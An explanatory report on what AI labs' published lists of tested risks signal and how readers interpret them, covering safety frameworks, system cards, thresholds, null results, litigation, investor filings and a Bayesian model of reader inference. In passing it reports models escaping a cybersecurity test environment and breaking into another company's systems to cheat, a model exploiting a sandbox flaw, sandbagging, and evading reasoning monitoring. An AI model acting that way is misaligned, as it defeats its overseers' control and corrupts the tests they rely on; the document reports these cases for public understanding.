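# Naming the risks an AI lab tests for: what the list signals and how the public reads it

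## What a lab's published list of tests is, and who reads it

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test a new model for dangers before they release it, and they publish the names of those dangers, or test categories. The categories include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running) and resource acquisition (a model obtaining money, computing power, accounts or human help). Many people see the categories but never read the results. Some conclude that the lab has seen its model do one of these things, some that the lab expects it to, and some that the lab wants attention.

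### Safety frameworks and system cards

The categories appear in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's standing policy. It states which dangers the lab tests for and the levels of ability, called thresholds, at which the lab will add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, nine of which use thresholds of ability.

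A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a lab releases with a particular model. It covers the tests the lab ran, their results and the safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, and the test categories are scattered through it. The chapter on the company's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks have their own chapter. A test of automated influence campaigns appears under "agentic safety", although its result bears on a threshold for harmful manipulation. The card also reports scores for spreadsheet work and organic chemistry.

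Few people read 200 pages, so labs also write summaries. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reduces the system card to seven numbered points. OpenAI (2026) logged additions to the full card on 22 and 29 September, after the release on 3 September. Two people who say they have seen "the list" may therefore have seen different things, and one may have seen only a news story.

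### One name, four meanings

A category name such as "cybersecurity" can refer to a danger the lab imagines, an ability it tests for, a test result, or a past incident.

A threat model, as labs use the term, is a plausible way an AI system could lead to catastrophe. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes one in which AI systems fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development. Anthropic concludes that the model does not reach that level of capability, but someone skimming the card will still see the words "weapons development".

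To test an ability, a lab has to go beyond naming it and build or borrow a test. The test's existence shows that somebody thought the ability worth measuring and found a way to measure it. This is some evidence of concern, but not of what the test found. By contrast, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, it was using the category name to report something it had found out about the model.

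Incidents are the hardest to separate from the rest because a test can become one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* treats the case as a combination of dangerous ability and loss of control. Anthropic reports a much smaller incident of its own, which it rated low in severity. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It gave recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason, whereas the category's earlier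 presence on the list had not raised the estimate.

### Capability tests, propensity tests, thresholds and null results

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a lab named Alder worries about resource acquisition, in particular about a model renting computers for itself.

Alder first runs a capability test, which measures what a model can do when it is given a task and helped to do its best. The engineers tell the model to rent a server without human help. They give it a browser, an email account and a small budget, and they repair any tool that breaks. The model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. Alder then runs a propensity test, which measures what a model tends to do without being told to. Alder gives the model a dull job, sorting invoices on a slow machine, and leaves a company payment card where the model can use it. Nobody mentions renting anything, and the model never rents a server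 in 500 runs.

"Our model can rent servers" and "our model does not rent servers" are now both fair reports of Alder's work, and a headline writer could pick either. Research supports distinguishing what a model can do from what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. Its example is a system that can assign staff to tasks perfectly well but does it badly because it favours one gender or age group. In the paper's experiments, measures of ability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for unsafe tendencies in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, also supports the distinction. General ability and safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 across the models tested,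 so more capable models were hardly any safer or less safe in their tendencies.

Real disclosures mix the two kinds of test in a single paragraph. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning when testers instructed it to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Omitting "when testers instructed it to" would change the meaning of the first finding and make it more alarming.

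Alder promises in its framework to block the model's access to payment systems if the model succeeds in at least 10 of 20 attempts. The model succeeded in six, so Alder releases it as it is. Alder chose the threshold, and a model that scores nine is not much safer than one that scores ten.

Most real thresholds are defined in words, and their names can mislead. For cyberattacks, "Critical" describes a model's ability, though an ordinary reader may take it to mean an emergency. Under the definition OpenAI published before Astra's release, a model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

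A lab may add safeguards because it can't rule out a risk, so an added safeguard also doesn't prove that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, and it applied the safeguards as though Mythos 5.1 did. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

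Alder's 0 out of 500 is a null result, meaning that the test did not find the danger it looked for, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 500 runs were independent and just like real use, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 0.6 per cent (by rule of thumb, three divided by the number of runs). Over a million such jobs, that could be as many as 6,000 rented servers. Test runs also differ from real use, because models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In experiments, some have performed below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says more bluntly that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful ability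 or behaviour.

Readers can also read too much into positive results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in a guide for policymakers that safety tests measure proxies, since nobody can carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps. Results depend a good deal on the proxy chosen. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 people did multi-stage work in a real laboratory, where mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they finished. The label "helps with biology" fits the first finding much better than the second.

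### Why the list is a choice

A lab could test for far more dangers than it does. Coverage varies even for the best-known dangers. METR found biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research in most frameworks, but self-replication in only some. The gaps are wider outside the leading companies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical categories in more than 90 per cent of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. So when a category is missing, the lab may have judged the danger remote, or it may never have looked into it.

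A category's presence is just as ambiguous. Most readers would assume that an earlier model did something worrying or came close to a threshold. But a lab may also run a test out of routine, which is probably common. Anthropic reports a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. It says that it doubts the results are a meaningful proxy, intends to drop the test, and includes the scores for completeness. Law is a third reason, now that California and the European Union have rules on how developers assess severe risks. A lab whose founders have long expected AI to escape human control may test for that before any model shows a sign of it. A lab may also name a risk for publicity. Fortune (2026), in an April article on hostility to AI, blamed the labs' own talk of danger for part of the public's fear and called fear "pretty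 effective marketing".

Readers cannot see which of these reasons applied, so they assume one, which is called the perceived motive. A lab's own explanation does not always settle the question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer as saying that its commitments rest on analyses of threat models "rather than speculations", and that it may add more dangers as it learns more. The study's assessors looked for a defined method behind that analysis, found none, and scored that part of the framework at zero.

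### Who reads it

Most members of the public want to know whether to worry and whether to keep using the product. They rarely open a system card, so they learn about it from journalists, who need a story that fits in a headline. Campus Technology's headline *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) is accurate, but the condition that the model needs the right tools and access appears in the body of the article, where fewer people will see it.

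Legislators want to know whether they can leave safety to the companies. They know less than the developer about what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. For a court, the list's date matters most, because if somebody suffers a harm that the lab had named a year earlier, the list is evidence that the lab had thought of it. The lab's lawyer may therefore prefer a shorter list, while the victim's lawyer will ask what the lab did after naming the harm.

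Investors read the list for financial reasons. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), a market analysis published the day after the release, reported both Astra's lead on benchmarks and the decline in how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Rivals read the list to learn how far ahead the lab is and how it built its tests.

Would-be attackers read the list for abilities to exploit and safeguards to get around. True information can help them, and a risk that comes from spreading it is called an information hazard. The word "cyberattacks" alone is of almost no use to an attacker, but a working method for drawing a dangerous ability out of a model could be very useful, which is why *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out such methods as possibly too sensitive to share. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for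 auditors to check the work, without publishing instructions for misuse or exposing themselves to theft by competitors. Software security has long used coordinated disclosure for a similar problem. The finder of a flaw tells the maker first and the public after an agreed delay.

A second article in Fortune (2026), from August, cites the historian Richard Popp's finding that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules to keep any hint of danger out of their advertising, because mentioning safety made people think of crashes. A passenger who is frightened by the safety briefing has learned nothing about the aircraft, since the crew would give the same briefing on any other. That fear is a false inference, a change of belief based on a wrong idea of why somebody disclosed something or what a test showed. An AI lab's list is harder to dismiss, because the lab chose the categories and knows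 things about the model that readers don't. Readers may learn something about the model from a new category, or the category may be as routine as a safety briefing. When is a reader right to become more worried because a lab tests for something?

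## Choosing which risks to name

What a named risk signals depends partly on who else names it. If every large lab lists cyberattacks, and a statute requires them to, then their appearance on one lab's list reveals hardly anything about that lab's models. A category that only one lab lists could reveal more, or that lab may just divide up the subject differently.

### The lists side by side

OpenAI keeps two lists of risks. The older one, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), separates Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and tests, from Research Categories, for which the company is still working out how harm could occur and how to test for it. The newer one, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy the law in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework in May and said the older one remained its foundation for managing the most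 serious risks.

The main documents for the other labs are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April; the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and the framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June. According to the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, Google DeepMind's previous version covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). The April update merged misalignment with AI research, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

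Two more lists come from governments. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is a September 2025 statute that defines "catastrophic risk" and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing it.

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

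| List | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Loss of control | AI research done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under research | Yes | No | Parts of it, under research | Yes, as "self-improvement" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN | Yes | Named, but no levels set | Yes | Under loss of control |
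| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | No threshold | No | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned systems | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one domain with AI research | Yes, in one domain with misalignment |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | Yes | No separate category |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate category |
| EU code of practice | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control |
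| California's SB 53 | CBRN | Only without human oversight | No | Yes, as evading control | No |

Chemical and biological weapons are on all eight lists, and so is some form of lost control. Cyberattacks are on seven, counting the narrow version in California's SB 53. That clause covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't cover a model that only helps a human hacker.

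Anthropic is the exception on cyberattacks, and its case shows how a list can mislead. Its policy has no threshold for them, so someone who had read only the policy would not expect the company's system card to give them a chapter. Nor would that reader expect Anthropic to have delayed a model's release by six weeks in November 2026 to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

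Anthropic also has the broadest category, automated research. Its threat model covers research in energy, robotics, weapons and AI, though Anthropic currently tests only AI research. OpenAI has separate Research Categories for sandbagging and self-replication, which it calls "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation".

Whether a lab lists manipulation as a risk partly tracks how it handles legal requirements. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code and, in a footnote, credits that chapter for the analysis behind its four domains. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and its list has no manipulation category. Anthropic signed, but it puts legal requirements in separate documents to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest.

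Some lists leave out nuclear weapons for different reasons: the lab can't properly check the risk, and the barriers to building a weapon are high. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary information is secret and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It adds that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

### Everyday harms

None of the six company lists has a category for scams, sexual deepfakes, discrimination or a lonely user's dependence on a chatbot. The labs leave such harms out on purpose. For these harms, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Meta points to its wider governance practices.

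SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has the same effect. It requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A scam that took $1,000 from each of two million people would cost them $2 billion, but a court might well treat it as two million separate incidents, each too small to qualify.

The labs in the table also have no category for military use, and SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the outside reviewers who grade the companies flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging harm.

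The same index gives some reason not to assume that a company with a longer list of risks is safer. xAI, with four domains that match the EU code, got a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, with three, rose from sixth to fourth. The comparison is weak because the grades cover much more than the lists, and xAI's current framework took effect only just before the index came out.

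### Additions and removals

Labs often add or remove risk categories for mundane reasons. Readers may naturally infer from an addition that the lab has found evidence of the risk, and from a removal that the danger has passed or the lab has lost interest.

In December 2025, xAI (2025) described two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later it named four domains. The increase came partly from splitting a category, since xAI counts both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use. The other addition, harmful manipulation, takes its name from the EU code. The higher total doesn't by itself show that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had become more dangerous, though a reader who compared the two lists might think so.

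Anthropic has also split an entry on its list. In March 2025 it divided its threshold for automated AI research into two and added another for models that could help moderately well-funded state weapons programmes, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. One of those revisions clarified a phrase in the February text about compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said that it meant the pace.

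Google DeepMind's first framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) listed four domains, including autonomy, which later stopped being a separate domain. In September 2025, the company added manipulation and extended its safety reviews to models that might resist being shut down. That update made the news, for example in SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). The April 2026 update introduced a new kind of capability level and merged two domains, but it was the first version to come out without a press release. Outsiders are likely to overrate announced changes and miss unannounced ones.

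### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's removal of persuasion is the clearest case, because there is now evidence of what happened to the ability afterwards. OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. In April 2025 it took persuasion off the list, which could look suspicious because that was the category where GPT-4o had its highest risk rating.

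OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (the rules it writes for its models' behaviour), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework also had a stricter test for which dangers to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger had to meet all five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits those criteria badly because propaganda is old, and its effects build up slowly and are difficult to measure before a model is in use.

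When Fortune reported the change in April 2025, its headline was that OpenAI no longer considered manipulation and mass disinformation a risk worth testing for before release. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told the magazine that the decision was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. OpenAI had said only that it would deal with the danger elsewhere, but a reader of the headline could easily conclude that the company had found the danger to be small.

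Etzioni was right about the trend. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. The study came out a little over a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks.

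This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to move the category. The study measured ability, and being able to raise more money than a canvasser doesn't mean a model has swung an election. OpenAI's argument was about method, and the company still makes it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* names harmful manipulation again, apparently because the EU code does, but calls the work "exploratory" and sets no levels. It estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories. OpenAI says that watching for influence campaigns after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for organised campaigns, but less convincing for a single conversation that changes someone's mind, because nobody is likely to report it as misuse.

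A danger's absence from a lab's list is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is serious, and that labs omit such a danger from their lists 40 per cent of the time when it is serious and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't. On finding it missing, the reader should lower the estimate to about 11 per cent. If labs omit serious dangers as often as minor ones, because they are difficult to measure or belong to another department, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

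### From a lab's list into law

Policymakers draw on the lists when they write AI laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Loss of control first appeared in the labs' documents as "autonomy", in OpenAI's 2023 trial framework and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework. In April 2025 OpenAI split it into Research Categories, including long-range autonomy and self-replication. The EU code then made loss of control one of its four named risks, with a definition that includes self-replication as a possible source. Two months after the code, SB 53 included both a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and a model that, without human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

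The category then returned to the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 defines loss of control by combining the EU's phrase about directing, modifying and shutting down a model with California's list of crimes. The definition omits self-replication, although the framework's highest level describes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity" against active resistance. Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and its second added loss of control.

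Loss of control appears in five company documents, a European code and an American statute, but much of that agreement comes from legislators and labs copying each other. It shows that the category has become standard, not that seven groups identified the danger independently.

Naming a risk category in an official text can have consequences. The US executive order on AI of June 2026 makes cyber ability the subject of a secret government benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers give the government up to 30 days with any model that reaches the benchmark's threshold before trusted partners get it.

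### What plaintiffs do with a named risk

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity test, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Foreseeability matters because American courts generally hold people responsible for harms that a reasonable person in their position would have seen coming.

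A published list of risks can help show that a harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, defines the risks it covers as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and names cyber offence and loss of control. The break-in, which became public in July, involved both. The definition would be very useful to a plaintiff, but OpenAI has a fair answer. The words "foreseeable and material" come from SB 53, so the company was using the statute's language. It could also have foreseen that models might one day enable large cyberattacks without foreseeing that these models would break out of this test.

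Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok. They want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs rely on these warnings more than on any test result to argue that the companies knew the risks of their products.

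Leaving a risk off its published list would give a lab only limited legal protection. Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and if four competitors and a statute name cyberattacks as a risk, a fifth lab can't easily claim that they were unforeseeable. Naming a risk may help the lab's defence if it can show that it tested for the danger and acted on the result. A lab is probably in the worst position if it names a risk, promises a safeguard and then doesn't build it.

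### What investors read

Anthropic also had to describe its risks to investors when it filed a registration statement, called an S-1, in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. American law makes a company liable if such a filing omits something important, so companies have an incentive to name every risk. The risks took up 90 pages (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026) and included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz still thought the filing played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that existential risk came up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible.

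Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared both with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

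"Doubling" here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, AI normally improves ninefold in a year, because developers use three times the computing power and use it three times as efficiently. At double the pace, it would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not based it on observations of current ones. It also dropped a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

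The first change has a parallel in a 2021 case about Alphabet, in which a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. The ruling gives any company a reason to change "may" to "has" once a risk has happened.

In the system card for its model Mythos 5.2, published a day before the last amendment, Anthropic said it was uncertain but did not think the model had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows the company to count a doubling it can "observe or expect". But someone who read only the filing and someone who read only the card would reach opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

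The evidence also puts Anthropic close to the threshold. METR, which had seen the unredacted August risk report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, according to Zinner. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Investors learned of the November decision from a legal filing, and everyone else had to hear about it from them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

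### Publicity and regulatory capture

Some critics think labs name catastrophic risks for commercial gain. One accusation is that frightening talk is advertising, since a model that might help bring down a power grid must be impressive. The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit its established companies and burden their rivals.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture more than once. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, and Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar charge in November 2025, saying that people were scaring the public with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe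 out freely downloadable models. LeCun had an interest too, because he was then at Meta, which released such models.

AI ethics researchers have an older complaint. In a 2023 statement on an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophes draws attention away from harms that companies are causing now. The labs' lists give this complaint some support because they omit everyday harms, the ones for which a company could owe compensation today.

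Defenders of the labs can argue that naming a risk hurts a lab's own interests. Plaintiffs now use Amodei's warnings as evidence. The six-week delay in November kept a finished product off the market, and according to Johnson, Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Although the delay also made headlines, a lab that wanted only headlines could have got them without giving up six weeks of sales.

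The rules so far don't fit the accusation of regulatory capture very well. SB 53 requires frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic asks regulators in its policy to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. LeCun's worry is harder to dismiss, because a rule that requires lasting control over who uses a model would burden companies that let anyone download their models most, whatever their size.

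Anthropic writes in its policy that it "cannot commit" to its strictest recommendations unilaterally, because careful developers would fall behind and the least careful would set the pace. A critic can read this as a company asking the state to slow its competitors, while a supporter can read it as an ordinary collective action problem of the kind that regulation exists to solve. Both could be right, since a rule can be good for the public and for Anthropic.

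Readers cannot tell a lab's motive from its list of risks alone, but they don't need to know the motive to judge the danger. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber ability in its coming model, Astra. The notice made Astra sound formidable and may have helped to sell it, but a warning that is good for business can also be true, and this one came weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

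### Whether to name a category

Suppose that Alder, the invented lab that tests whether its model rents servers, is deciding whether to add persuasion to its list.

The best reason to add it is that naming a risk publicly constrains Alder a little. Outsiders can ask for the result, compare it with last year's and notice if the category disappears. The controversy over OpenAI's removal of persuasion was possible only because OpenAI had listed it. Researchers and officials also learn where to look while there is still time to prepare. If Alder sells in Europe and follows the EU code, it has to deal with manipulation anyway, and leaving that risk off the main list would only send readers to a second document.

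The best reason not to add the risk to the list is that Alder may have no good test for it. Naming a risk without a good test suggests coverage that doesn't exist, which may be worse than an obvious gap. Each new name also draws attention from the others, needlessly worries some readers, and gives a future plaintiff something to quote. Lab staff who have a list to get through may also stop looking for dangers that aren't on it.

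There is a strong case for naming a risk that most competitors and the law already name, because naming it adds little alarm and leaving it out offers little legal protection. For a risk that only Alder worries about, a fair test is whether any result would change what Alder does. If a high persuasion score would lead Alder to delay a release or add a safeguard, persuasion belongs among the tracked categories, with a threshold. If no score would change anything yet, Alder can still list persuasion as a subject of research, as OpenAI does with self-replication, and say what it would need to learn before tracking it. If Alder later hands persuasion to the team that investigates misuse, it should keep the name on the list, note where the work has gone, and have that team publish its findings.

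## Estimating what readers will infer from a named test

Once a lab has settled on its list, it can try to estimate how each name will change the beliefs of someone who reads nothing else. Food regulators faced a similar problem earlier. When a government requires a label such as "contains GM ingredients", shoppers have to guess why, and those who guess that scientists have found something wrong may not buy the product. *Drawing False Inferences from Mandated Disclosures* (Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein, 2019) develops a theory of how people make these guesses and tests it on 1,675 people. The theory concerns governments and consumer products, so applying it to AI labs' test categories extends it, and parts of it fit badly.

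### How far a belief should move

A reader's prior (p₀) is the probability they give to a danger being real before they see the disclosure. The perceived accuracy (a) is how often they think the discloser's evidence gives the right answer. In the simplest version, a is the same whether or not the danger is real. If a is 90 per cent, the reader expects the evidence to point to harm in 90 per cent of cases where the danger is real and in 10 per cent of cases where it isn't.

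The last quantity is the perceived motive (q), which is how likely the reader thinks it is that the discloser acted on evidence of harm. The remaining probability, 1 − q, covers every reason to make the same disclosure without such evidence, such as routine, a legal duty or a belief in openness.

A real danger then gets named with probability qa + 1 − q, and an unreal one with probability q(1 − a) + 1 − q. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when evidence arrives, gives the reader's new belief, p₁:

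p₁ = p₀(qa + 1 − q) / [p₀(qa + 1 − q) + (1 − p₀)(q(1 − a) + 1 − q)]

If q is zero, readers' beliefs don't change, because a name that would have appeared anyway carries no information. If q is 1, only the prior and the accuracy, a, matter. Readers who are already certain don't change their belief, whatever they think of the motive. With a at 90 per cent and q at 1, the largest possible increase is from 25 to 75 per cent, while a reader who starts at 1 per cent reaches only about 8 per cent.

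Both a and q are the reader's own estimates, so a reader can do the calculation correctly and still be far from the truth if they are wrong about why the lab published the name.

### Three readers and one clean result

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, adds self-replication to its list. Ruth, Tom and Ines each think there is a 10 per cent chance that Alder's new model can self-replicate, and each expects Alder's evidence to be right 90 per cent of the time. They disagree only about why Alder added the category. Ruth is sure that Alder lists a danger only when it has evidence (q = 1), and Tom thinks this is as likely as not (q = 0.5). Ines has read several other labs' frameworks and thinks the category is almost certainly routine (q = 0.1).

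If 100 of 1,000 labs like Alder have a model with the ability, Ruth expects 90 of them to find evidence and list the category, along with 90 of the other 900 that find evidence by mistake. Half of the labs that list it would then have a model with the ability, so her belief rises to 50 per cent. Ines expects nearly every lab to list it, 99 of the 100 and 819 of the other 900, so her belief rises only to 11 per cent.

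Alder then reports a null result. Its test detects the ability in 60 per cent of models that have it and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of models that don't. It therefore finds nothing in 40 per cent of models with the ability and 95 per cent of models without it.

| Reader | q | Before the list | After seeing the category | After the null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
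| Tom | 0.5 | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| Ines | 0.1 | 10% | 11% | 5% |

Ruth now thinks the danger is three times as likely as she did before Alder published anything, even though Alder reported only that it found no problem.

The null result doesn't close the gap between Ruth and Ines because it is equally strong evidence for both. It multiplies each reader's odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't) by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. But the category's name had already multiplied Ruth's odds by nine and Ines's by only 1.09. Ruth ends at nearly four times her original odds, and Ines at less than half of hers. They disagree about why Alder tested for the risk, and the result is almost no evidence about that.

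A better test could bring Ruth's estimate back to 10 per cent, but with the same rate of false alarms it would have to catch about 89 per cent of real abilities instead of 60. Three null results from the weaker test would bring her estimate to 7 per cent if the tests were independent, but tests that one lab runs on one model tend to miss the same things.

Alder can apply the same calculation to its whole readership. If about one reader in five reasons like Ruth and the rest reason like Ines, the average belief ends at 10 per cent, where it began. If a larger share reason like Ruth, publishing the category and a clean result leaves readers more worried on average than saying nothing would. These figures are invented, and the outcome is sensitive to them. For example, someone who reasons like Ruth but starts at 30 per cent rises to 79 per cent on seeing the category named, and the null result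 brings them down only to 62 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that Alder's reason for listing self-replication was separate from the test. Some readers will suppose that Alder listed it because the test found it. If they read as far as the null result, that result will remove their reason for alarm entirely.

Anyone putting survey answers into the formula has to be careful about when they ask for q, which is what the reader thinks of the discloser *before* the name appears. Labs that need evidence rarely list anything (18 per cent of the time in this example), so the appearance of a category is itself a reason to suspect that the listing is routine. If Tom starts with an even split, he should finish with only a 15 per cent chance that evidence was behind the listing, which puts his belief in the danger at 16 per cent. If he instead tells a pollster, after seeing the list, that the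 chance is even, his belief in the danger should be 30 per cent, halfway between 10 and 50, and still about 15 per cent after the null result. Most people form a view of the motive only after seeing the disclosure, so the higher figures are probably more useful to a lab.

### The experiment on GM food and an invented ingredient

Bar-Gill and colleagues ran their experiment online with American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants read about genetically modified (GM) food, and others read about Z25, an invented preservative that nobody could already have had an opinion about.

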